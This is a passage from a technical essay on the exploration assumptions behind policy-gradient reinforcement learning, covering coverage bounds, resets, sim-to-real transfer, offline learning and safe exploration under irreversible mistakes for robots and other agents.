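|---|---|
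| Gradient ascent directly on the action probabilities | of order D²nm/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Gradient ascent on softmax scores | reaches the best return in the limit, with no rate |
| The same with a log barrier | of order D²n²m²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Natural policy gradient on softmax scores | at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) |

For 100 states, two actions, D = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the full version of the first bound is about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ updates. This is a worst-case guarantee and a poor forecast of real runs. The bound's scaling is more informative, since a tenfold increase in D multiplies it by 100. Xiao later proved a sharper bound for the same algorithm. It depends on 1/ε instead of 1/ε² and on the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the sixth, but it still grows with D².

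For a softmax policy, the gradient with respect to the score of action a in state s is

d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a)/(1 − γ)

If the agent never visits state s, then d(s) is zero and the score of an action in s does not change, however good the action is. The convergence proof for softmax policies therefore assumes that training can start in every state. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the method still converges without this assumption.

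The log barrier in the third row is an extra term in the objective, proportional to the average of log π(a|s) over all states and actions. It falls towards minus infinity as the probability of any action approaches zero. This makes it possible to prove a definite convergence rate, because the algorithm can't abandon a good action too early, but it also prevents the algorithm from abandoning a harmful one. If a designer fixed the probability of a dangerous action at zero, the objective would be minus infinity, so this guarantee holds only if the algorithm is allowed to try every action.

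Assumptions of this kind are still standard. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assume that a run can start in any state except the terminal one. For tasks without an end, they also assume ergodicity under every policy, which means the agent can get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows. This is a very strong recovery assumption. A robot that can stand still violates it, because under the policy of always standing still, the robot never leaves its starting position.

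### A chain where the gradient vanishes

Agarwal and colleagues also showed that methods based on the size of the gradient need some condition on coverage. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states. The agent starts at one end and receives a reward of 1 per step once it has reached the other. In each of the H states between the ends, one of four actions moves it a step forward and the other three move it a step back. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), so distant rewards still count.

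Suppose the policy picks the forward action with a positive probability below 1/4 in every state. The agent can then reach every state, and the best policy outperforms the current one by at least (H + 1)/8, apart from a negligible term. Yet for long chains the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). Choosing a different initial policy does not reliably avoid the problem, because in any state at least one of the four actions has a probability of 1/4 or less, and the forward action may be that one.

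The bound applies to the ordinary gradient only when H is about 562 or more. At that length, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁶⁷, while the shortfall is at least 70. Much shorter chains are already difficult. With H = 20 and a forward probability of exactly 1/4, an agent that has just left the start reaches the far end before falling back about once in 5.2 billion attempts, so a gradient estimate from any realistic number of runs would be zero.

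The gradient is tiny both near the best policy and at a policy that hardly ever reaches the reward, so its size does not distinguish the two. Measuring the curvature doesn't help for long chains, because many of the higher derivatives are just as small. This is a weakness of the method rather than the task, because older algorithms that explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

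### A corridor of 20 steps

In the chain, a wrong action loses one step. A corridor where a wrong action ends the run shows more directly how many trials poor coverage requires. It has 20 cells, each with one wrong action and one correct action that leads to the next cell. The only reward, 1, comes after the last cell.

In the earlier example, the agent must make 20 correct choices in a row to succeed. With a uniform policy, which gives both actions the same probability, it succeeds about once in 2²⁰ (about 1,050,000) runs and learns nothing before then. If each wrong action were a fall from a ledge, a robot would fall about 1,050,000 times before its first success.

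Now suppose that each run starts in a randomly chosen cell. Half the runs that start in the last cell succeed, as do a quarter of those that start in the cell before it, and so on. Overall, about 1 run in 20 succeeds. Only the starting points have changed, not the policy or the permitted actions. D is now at most 20, leaving aside the end states, where there is nothing to decide, whereas it is infinite when every run starts in the first cell.

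Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable starting distribution avoids the need for strategic exploration. In effect, someone has already done the exploring for the agent. A programmer can place a simulated robot in cell 15 with a line of code, but a real robot may have to walk through the first 14 cells to get there.

### Does the natural gradient escape the problem?

The natural policy gradient, in the last row of the table, looks like an exception because its bound contains neither D nor the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound guarantees success within 20,000 updates, even from a single starting state.

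The reason is the division by the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each action in each state, this division cancels the factor d(s), and the update becomes

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp(ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ))

where η is the step size. A state that the agent visits once in a million runs gets as large an update as one it visits every time, if the advantages are equal. In the corridor, a uniform policy reaches the last cell about once in 524,000 runs. The right action there has an advantage of 0.5, ignoring discounting. The ordinary gradient shrinks this by a factor of 524,000, while the natural gradient uses it in full. The last cell therefore improves at once, which makes the cell before it more valuable, and the improvement spreads back to the start.

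But the algorithm needs the value of the advantage in the last cell, which is 0.5. An exact gradient contains this information for every state the agent could reach, so someone must have calculated it from a model of the environment or tried the actions there. When the algorithm works from recorded runs, an unvisited state contributes zero to both the gradient and the Fisher matrix, and the standard calculation leaves the policy in that state unchanged.

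The exception disappears when the agent has to learn from experience. According to *PC-PG*, if every run starts in the same state, both ordinary and natural policy gradients need at least on the order of m^H samples in the worst case. As before, m is the number of actions, but H is now 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. With two actions, m^H is 2²⁰ for γ = 0.95, the same number as in the corridor, and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99.

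Agarwal and colleagues give a guarantee for natural gradients with sampled data. It assumes that the algorithm can start a run from a state and first action drawn from a chosen distribution, then follow any policy, and stop whenever it needs to. This assumption includes all three parts of unrestricted exploration. The chosen starts can provide coverage, the freedom to follow any policy is permission, and the ability to stop and start again is recovery. Taking the drawn first action also requires permission, since it may be one that no sensible policy would take.

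The coefficient also appears in bounds with faster rates. Xiao showed that natural gradient needs only about D/(1 − γ) × log(2/((1 − γ)ε)) updates if the step size grows by a factor of 1/γ each time. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and D = 20, this is about 20,000 updates, compared with 2 million from the bound in the table. With D = 2,000, the faster method's bound also rises to about 2 million. When Xiao added sampling from a simulator, the bound on the number of samples grew with the cube of D.

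### Seeking coverage actively

*PC-PG* removes the assumption about starting states. Its algorithm, whose full name is Policy Cover–Policy Gradient, always starts in the same state and builds up its own coverage. It keeps a collection of all the policies it has learned, called the policy cover, and works in rounds:

1. Run the policies in the cover and record which combinations of state and action they visit. At first, the cover contains only a uniform policy.
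2. Give a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) to every combination that the cover as a whole rarely visits, and no bonus to the others.
3. Train a new policy with natural gradients on the reward plus the bonus. For each training run, an old policy from the cover first takes the agent to some state, and the new policy takes over from there.
4. Add the new policy to the cover and return to step 1.

In the corridor, 1,000 runs of the uniform policy reach the sixth cell about 31 times and the eleventh about once. The later cells therefore carry a bonus, and the next policy learns to walk towards them. Once that policy is added to the cover, new runs can start exploring from further along the corridor, which extends the familiar region. The old policies remain in the cover, so the agent can still reach the cells it has already explored.

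*PC-PG* proved that this procedure finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ). The same holds for certain larger problems with a linear structure. On some tasks in the experiments, an earlier novelty bonus, random network distillation, did not reliably find the best policy.

The algorithm must be able to explore more freely than PPO. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is 100, which equals the highest return the agent could earn from ordinary rewards, so no reward can make an unfamiliar action unattractive. In a state with several unfamiliar actions, the policy picks among them at random. The robot arm would therefore keep knocking over glasses until the policies in the cover had tried that action often enough.

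The algorithm also keeps using old policies. When the cover holds ten policies, about one training run in ten still begins with the uniform policy from the first round. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can return to the start at any moment, so it still depends on recovery.

This preference for unfamiliar regions is hard to remove without losing the guarantee. An algorithm with no information about an unvisited region cannot rule out that the best policy leads through it. It therefore has to visit such regions, with no way to tell beforehand which are dangerous. Prior knowledge could shorten the search, but the proof does not assume any.

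Ordinary policy optimisation explores less, and too little to find the best policy, but it is still unsafe. A uniform policy needs about 1,050,000 runs for one success in the corridor. In those runs, it takes the wrong action in the first cell about 524,000 times and reaches the last cell about twice. A learner that remembered every wrong action would fall at most 20 times, and 10 times on average. Systematic exploration would therefore be much safer here for a robot that can survive a fall. A robot that one fall would destroy has only an even chance of getting past the first cell with either method.

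## Why was the assumption accepted, and where does it do no harm?

Researchers developed policy optimisation largely on games and simulated robots, where a bad action harms nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute most of reinforcement learning's successes to simulators, in which agents can try different behaviours "without meaningful consequences". When a simulated robot falls, the program starts the next run, and the only loss is computing time. A computer can simulate the million falls in the corridor in minutes.

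### Games and final scores

Researchers also scored their agents in a way that made harm during training easy to overlook. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned dozens of Atari 2600 games into standard test problems. In its original protocol, an agent played 5,000 games while learning and then 500 more with learning switched off. Its score was the average over the last 500, so the 5,000 training games did not count, however badly the agent played them.

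Later researchers used many other protocols. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommended reporting performance at intervals during training to show whether agents kept improving with more data. This would reveal slow learning but would not measure harm. Even the loss of a life was treated as a technical detail. Some researchers ended a training run whenever the agent lost a life, hoping to teach it to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues advised against this because it relied on game-specific knowledge and its benefit was doubtful.

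*Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observed that typical tasks in Atari and OpenAI Gym, another widely used collection, focused on learning performance and paid little attention to safety. This was reasonable for games, where there is nothing to protect, but scoring only the final policy hides a difference that matters for real machines. Two robots whose final policies never hit anything get the same final score, even if one hit 50 objects during a million steps of training and the other hit 5,000. Ray and colleagues proposed also reporting the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training. With a cost of 1 per collision, the two robots have cost rates of 0.00005 and 0.005.

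### Training in a simulator and deploying a fixed policy

The best defence of unrestricted exploration is that it can take place entirely in a simulator. The agent can try any action there, and the designer stops the learning before the real machine runs the policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that the more exploration happens in simulation, the fewer opportunities there are for catastrophe.

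A policy trained in a simulator still has to work in the real world. Simulators simplify physics, and the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls the resulting differences between simulated and real environments the "reality gap". Optimisation makes these differences more serious because it pushes the policy towards whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only there.

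Suppose a robot hand holds a cup weighing 6 newtons between two fingers. The cup stays in place if each finger presses with at least 6/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is always 0.5 in the simulator and the reward slightly favours a gentle grip, the policy learns to press with 6 newtons per finger. A real cup with μ = 0.45 needs about 6.7 newtons per finger, so the hand drops it every time.

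The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training. Let ξ stand for the uncertain physical quantities, such as friction and mass, and let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of the policy with parameters θ when the physics is ξ. The simulator draws a new ξ for each run, and the algorithm solves

maximise E[ J(θ, ξ) ], averaged over the random draws of ξ

If the simulator draws μ from between 0.4 and 0.6, a grip of 7.5 newtons holds every cup. When a dropped cup is penalised much more heavily than a firm grip, the policy learns roughly that force, which also works for the real cup. The designer only needs to know a range that contains the true friction.

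The range can be too wide. If μ can be as low as 0.2, the slipperiest cup needs 15 newtons, so no single force works across the whole range for a paper cup that collapses at 10. *ZEST* (2026), which trained robots to perform athletic movements, varied friction and the masses of the robot's parts, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robot at random times. It kept these variations modest because too much variability can make a policy overly conservative or aggressive.

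*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) uses "zero-shot transfer" to mean running a policy trained in simulation on a real machine without further training. The paper reports no known theoretical bound on the reality gap under domain randomisation that covers continuous actions, such as torques. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), a humanoid robot's error in following six reference movements averaged 1.14 in reality and 0.80 in the randomised simulator. *BFM-Zero* describes the gap, about 0.01 radians per joint, as acceptable and attributes part of it to the robot's random starting pose. The real error was still about 40% larger, which could matter for a task with little margin for error.

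### A humanoid robot that opens doors

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to walk up to a door, open it and go through. On the real robot, the policy receives only images from a colour camera and measurements of the robot's own movement. An existing controller handles the details of walking. All the training took place in simulation, in three phases:

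1. PPO trained a "teacher" policy with information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact position of the handle and the forces on each part of the hand. Many runs started from saved states partway through the task.
2. A "student" policy, with access only to the camera and the robot's own measurements, learned to imitate the teacher.
3. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) improved the student, mainly by rewarding successful runs. GRPO is a variant of PPO that has no critic and instead compares each run's return with the average of a group of runs.

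The simulator varied the door's size, the resistance of its hinge and handle, the surface materials and the camera position, and used 5,233 lighting backgrounds. To test whether the visual variation helped, Xue and colleagues ran the policy on doors not used in training, apparently in simulation, with 120 attempts per condition. Depending on the type of door, the policy succeeded in 81–86% of attempts with full variation and 5–20% without any.

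On real doors, the fixed policy succeeded in 83% of attempts. Expert human operators, controlling the same robot through a virtual-reality headset, succeeded in 80%, and operators with less than a day's experience in 60%. The policy was roughly a quarter faster than the experts. Chance could easily produce the difference of 3 percentage points between the policy and the experts, even with 100 attempts each. The operators were also steering an awkward machine, so these results don't show how the policy compares with people opening doors by hand.

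Exploration during training put no real door or robot at risk. Xue and colleagues report that early attempts to grasp the handle led to collisions, excessive motor torque and the risk of falling. The 17% of attempts that failed on real doors may have been hazardous, but the policy was no longer exploring by then.

### When the simulator is wrong

The defence works only if someone can build a good enough simulator. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many real-world problems have none. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

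Even a good simulator can contain an error that nobody notices until the machine is used in the real world. Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, learned its strokes entirely in simulation and used them in real play without further training. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), only matches against increasingly strong opponents revealed to the team that its physics model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so balls that landed on the table in the simulator flew too far in reality.

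The team needed fast real shots to find the error, and got them only once the robot was good enough to play people who hit that hard. A wrong prediction in table tennis loses the robot a point, but a similar error about rare conditions in a power grid could damage equipment before anyone knew the simulator was wrong.

### People are hard to simulate

A table tennis simulator must model the opponent as well as the ball. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) explains that Ace had to play increasingly strong players to collect data on how they play. The team added shots from these matches to the simulator, corrected its physics and retrained the policy. Between February and April 2026, Ace won at least one match against seven of eight professionals.

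This is Sony AI's own account, and five of the nine sessions had no external umpires. The team had also enlarged the neural networks and fitted stronger motors, so the results do not isolate the contribution of the human data. They do show that the designers could not write down in advance how skilled people would play, even in a game with fixed rules.

Collecting such data exposes people to an imperfect policy. Early players wore helmets, pads and glasses, and Sony AI removed some of this protection only after safety certification. Ray and colleagues expected researchers to move towards training directly in the real world because people are hard to simulate. One of their examples is a system that answers questions about medical emergencies. A bad answer could hurt a patient while the system was still collecting the data it lacked.

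### Learning that continues on the real machine

The defence also holds only if learning stops before deployment. If the designer leaves PPO running, the policy keeps its random noise and the robot goes on exploring. The robot from the speed-limit example would exceed its limit about 1,100 times an hour if it made 50 decisions per second, as the door-opening policy does, but never with learning and noise switched off. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) calls for safety guarantees during learning as well as for the finished policy.

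Beijing Daily's *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026) reports that a student team at Tsinghua University trained a humanoid robot to play table tennis by combining simulation with fine-tuning on the physical robot before a tournament in August 2026. Some members played against it for six or seven hours a day, wearing motion-capture suits to record data. The robot won its group but did not reach the semi-finals. The article does not describe the fine-tuning algorithm, so it is evidence of training on a real robot near people, but not of how freely the robot explored.

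Engineers can also move the new learning back into a simulator. After a robot fails at a task, *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates simulated situations that resemble the failure and learns from those. In tests with three, five and seven objects, with 100 attempts at each number, it succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 48% for ordinary randomisation. It learns to predict the effects of the robot's skills and does not use policy optimisation, so PPO might not gain as much. The method also needs a failure to learn from, so the first one still happens in the real world.

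### Learning from logged data

The other way to avoid live exploration is offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a log of what people or an earlier policy did. It needs no simulator, but the algorithm has to evaluate a new policy π from runs produced by an old policy b.

The standard correction, importance weighting, applies the probability ratios from PPO to whole runs. It multiplies the contribution of each logged run by

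w = π(a₀|s₀)/b(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × …

with one factor for every action in the run. If π would choose the logged actions twice as often as b did, the run counts double. With these weights, the policy gradient estimate is correct on average, provided that b sometimes takes every action that π might take. But the estimate becomes unreliable as the policies diverge, because a few rare runs receive enormous weights.

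Suppose a robot arm chooses between the side grip and the top grip ten times in a run, and the logged policy picked the side grip with probability 0.2 each time. A common rule of thumb estimates how many fresh runs the logged runs are worth by dividing the number of logged runs by the average of w².

| Probability of a side grip under π | Weight for each side grip | Weight for each top grip | Average of w² over ten choices | Worth of 1 million logged runs |
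|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.17 | about 856,000 fresh runs |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.75 | 9.3 | about 107,000 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 | 131,000 | about 8 |

In the last row, the new policy makes ten side grips in a row in about 11% of its runs. The old policy did so in about one in 10 million runs, so the log probably contains no such run. If it does contain one, that run gets a weight of about a million and dominates the estimate.

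PPO limits this problem by collecting fresh data every few updates and weighting each action separately, which avoids the long product. An offline algorithm cannot collect fresh data, so it must either stay close to the logged policy, which limits how much it can improve, or rely on a critic's estimates for actions that the log hardly contains. If careful people produced the log, dangerous actions will be among the rare ones, and the log will contain little evidence that they are dangerous.

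Checking the result without live trials is difficult too. *From prediction to execution*, a review of AI models for badminton tactics, describes research that applied offline learning to shot selection and evaluated the learned policy mainly with a reward model, which is itself an estimate. If that model is wrong about an unusual shot, the mistake may not show until someone plays it.

### Who bears the consequences of a trial action?

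Whether unrestricted exploration is acceptable in a particular set-up depends on who or what bears the consequences of actions that the agent takes only because its policy is random or has just changed. In an Atari game or the door simulator, those actions affect only the computer's memory. When a robot learns alone in a cage, they can damage the robot, and someone has to pay for repairs. When it learns with people in reach, they can also harm those people, who may not have agreed to take part. A software agent in a sandbox is comparable to a simulated robot only if its actions cannot affect anything outside the sandbox.

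Who bears the consequences of trial and error can change during a project. Ace's exploration harmed nobody in the simulator, but each retrained version then faced a human player. With logged data, the people present when the behaviour policy b acted bore the consequences of the original trials, and the first users of the learned policy π bear the consequences of its errors.

Exploration that does no harm in simulation can still produce a policy that does harm in the real world. If the reward doesn't penalise knocking over glasses, a robot arm trained in simulation will knock over real ones, even though it no longer explores.

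## What happens when a mistake cannot be undone?

Theorists often rule out permanent losses, such as a robot arm breaking its only cup, by assuming the environment is ergodic. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, so that it can eventually recover from any mistake. The convergence proofs use a stronger version, which requires this to be possible under every policy.

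Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a "harmless technical assumption" although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Ergodicity means that an agent can always get back to where it was, which makes exploration simple because the agent can go wherever it has rarely been. A robot helicopter that explored like this would crash early, and it cannot recover from a crash on its own. A human beginner lifts the helicopter just off the ground, puts it down again, and tries the controls only at heights from which the helicopter would land safely if switched off.

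### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel turn the beginner's caution into a definition. Suppose that someone may recall the agent to a home state at any step, with probability 1 − γ. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability of returning accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. The agent must use a single return policy for all the environments it considers possible. Being certain that a way back exists is therefore not enough if the agent cannot tell whether it is up or left.

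With γ = 0.99, the recall comes after about 100 steps on average. If the helicopter has a 1 in 1,000 risk of crashing at each step, it survives until the recall with probability 0.91. To be 0.98-safe, it must keep the risk below about 1 in 4,850 per step. At that limit, the probability that it returns from all 50 of 50 independent flights is only 0.36.

The simpler approach of forbidding a list of dangerous states and actions doesn't always work, because whether a state or action is safe can depend on the rest of the policy. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no way out. Safety also depends on the number of visits. If a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing under a robot at each crossing, the robot has a 0.81 probability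 of surviving two crossings and a 0.35 probability of surviving ten.

### A stricter rule that is easier to check

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a map on which the agent has a chance of returning home only if the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether the agent had such a chance could therefore solve the puzzle.

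Moldovan and Abbeel replace the definition with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Averaging over the possible environments would be even easier, but it can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged environment, each attempt to pass through it succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.999. In reality, the probability is still 0.5 after ten attempts, because a locked gate stays locked.

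Their condition keeps the average but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If a move either always works or always fails, and q is the probability that it works, the penalty for each attempt is 2q(1 − q). This is zero when the agent knows the outcome. For the gate it is 0.5, which cancels the gate's entire chance of success, so the gate counts as locked. Every policy that meets the condition is δ-safe, but the condition also excludes some δ-safe policies.

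The algorithm first finds the best policy for getting back, then the best exploration policy that meets the condition. After each step it updates its beliefs and plans again. Moldovan and Abbeel tested it on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and never get out. They scored it by how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (the entropy of its height map) after 15,000 steps.

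| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Without a safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as the most cautious version. A condition based on the averaged environment did just as badly, even at a level of 0.98. These scores come from a single area, so the size of the differences may not carry over to other terrain. The rover had a map from orbit and could measure heights from a distance, whereas with PPO it would have learned about the crater by driving into it.

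### How resets hide the problem

Policy gradient training usually avoids the issue by returning the agent to a starting state after each run. Resets are also part of the mathematics. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that the discounted distribution of visited states is the long-run distribution of a process that resets with probability 1 − γ at every step, where γ is the discount factor. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) says that typical training environments reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which "hides the costs" of resetting. *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that with a physical robot, someone has to program the reset or carry it out by hand.

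Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 risk per step of making a mistake that it cannot undo. If it is reset every 100 steps, it makes about 950 of these mistakes in a million training steps, but it is in working order about 95% of the time. Without resets, the first mistake ends its learning, after about 1,000 steps on average. A graph of the robot's returns with resets would show steady learning, even though the risk per step is the same.

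Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, write the probability of avoiding a permanent trap for t steps as

(1 − ε₀) × (1 − ε₁) × … × (1 − εₜ₋₁)

where each ε is the risk at that step. If the risk always stays above some fixed positive level, the product tends to zero. Fixed Gaussian noise near a ledge can have this effect. An agent that learns quickly enough may still escape. If its risk starts at 0.001 and falls by 0.1% at each step, it has a 37% chance of never falling into the trap.

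### Learning without resets

Removing resets makes learning harder even when every mistake is reversible. Sharma and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, with resets at intervals from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply as resets became rarer. A change to the critic's update largely fixed the problem for the cheetah, which only has to keep running. It did not help the fish, which has to reach a target and then move away before it can practise again. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also found that PPO and four other algorithms did significantly worse without resets.

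A common remedy is to learn a second policy that prepares for the next attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, this policy returns the agent to its usual starting states. In R3L, the system in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it moves the robot to unfamiliar states instead. Sharma and colleagues compared several such methods on simulated tasks, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps.

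| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned return to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL, which chooses its own practice starts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The special methods did well with the mug, but agents learned the peg task only with frequent resets. Sharma and colleagues suggest that agents without resets drift away from the useful states, which is a failure of coverage. The drift may help when learning succeeds. When the mug task began from random positions, two of the policies learned with rare resets lost 2% and 14% of their performance, while the policy learned with frequent resets lost 37%.

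Shaik and Venkataraman studied what happens when recovery becomes impossible. They used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to push objects towards targets, and gradually moved the targets closer to the edge of the table. The share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 without resets, but stayed at zero with them. Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, to check that the tasks near the edge were not simply harder. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could retrieve them, and no run ended with the object out of reach.

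Learned reset policies did not protect the agent in a simpler navigation task, where a force stronger than its motors pulled it into a trap. At the hardest setting, almost all runs with these methods ended in the trap, while none did when the force was weak enough to escape. Early warning may not help either. In another test, where a cube was already sliding towards the edge of the table, a learned detector predicted the falls accurately, but the arm could not get in front of the cube. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

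### Agents that must try everything

A better exploration strategy cannot remove the danger if the agent must find the best behaviour in any environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those that never reset. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, its expected future return eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap can meet this standard because nothing better is possible from there.

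Their main assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent cannot obtain nearly maximal rewards forever in its actual environment. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent has repeated opportunities to drive off a ledge but does so only five times.
2. Another possible environment is identical up to the sixth time and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never finds out which of the two it is in, so it behaves the same way in both.
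3. In the second environment, the agent would miss the maximum reward forever and would not be asymptotically optimal. An agent with this guarantee must therefore try every behaviour again and again, for as long as the opportunity recurs.
4. If a behaviour destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n separate attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 and 1,000 attempts, this is about 0.00004.

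Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have to lose much of its ability to act before such opportunities stopped recurring. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program. A permanent railing beside the ledge might also prevent a fall without making a robot less useful.

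The theorem does not apply to PPO, which has no guarantee of asymptotic optimality. It also does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, so the agent might do years of useful work first. Step 2 of the argument fails if the agent can rule out in advance that driving off a ledge ever leads to lasting rewards.

An agent that weighs risks by their probability may sensibly stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe one that can always get a reward of 0.5 per step or test an alternative that might start giving 1 at some unknown time. After an unsuccessful test at step 100, another test is worth at most 0.455 on average, against 0.5 for not testing. The agent may miss a better option by stopping, but it would have to keep testing forever to rule that out.

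### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action it believes is best. Because it begins with finite uncertainty, its need for help tends to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

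In a 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, Mentee outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents and its own mentor, and handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The mentor knew where all the traps were and otherwise moved at random, so the safety knowledge came from outside Mentee. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee may still destroy itself when it acts on a mistaken belief. The full version is an idealisation that has to consider every computable environment.

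Later work gives stronger results under narrower assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn high reward, in settings with no resets and an unlimited number of states. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of requests for help both tend to zero.

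The agent asks for help in unfamiliar states and otherwise relies on what it has learned in similar ones. If similar-looking states need different actions, the guarantee fails. Progress may also be slow, since the bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With only six dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16,000 times as many steps.

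### When the average over runs misleads

Ergodicity has a second meaning, which concerns rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward process as ergodic if the average over many runs at one time step equals the average over time in a single endless run. Policy optimisation maximises expected return, which is an average over runs. If the two averages differ, an individual agent may do badly under a policy with a high expected return.

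In one example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and yields 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps, but carries a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot for good. The direct route has the higher expected return per trip, 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points. But a robot that always takes it survives 100 trips with probability 0.37 and 500 trips with probability 0.007. Its average reward over unlimited time is zero, compared with 80 points per trip on the safe route.

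The expected return of a single trip leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot will never make, and counting them can correct the choice of route. A robot on the direct route can expect to earn 8,910 points over its whole life, which a robot on the safe route exceeds after 112 trips. However, discounting can make the direct route look better again. With γ = 0.99 per time step, the direct route is worth about 770 points and the safe route about 350. The safe route is worth more only if γ is above about 0.9992.

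A longer horizon does not help in their other example, a betting game. An agent starts with 100 and stakes a share F of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. It wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. If it stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, although three of the four are losses.

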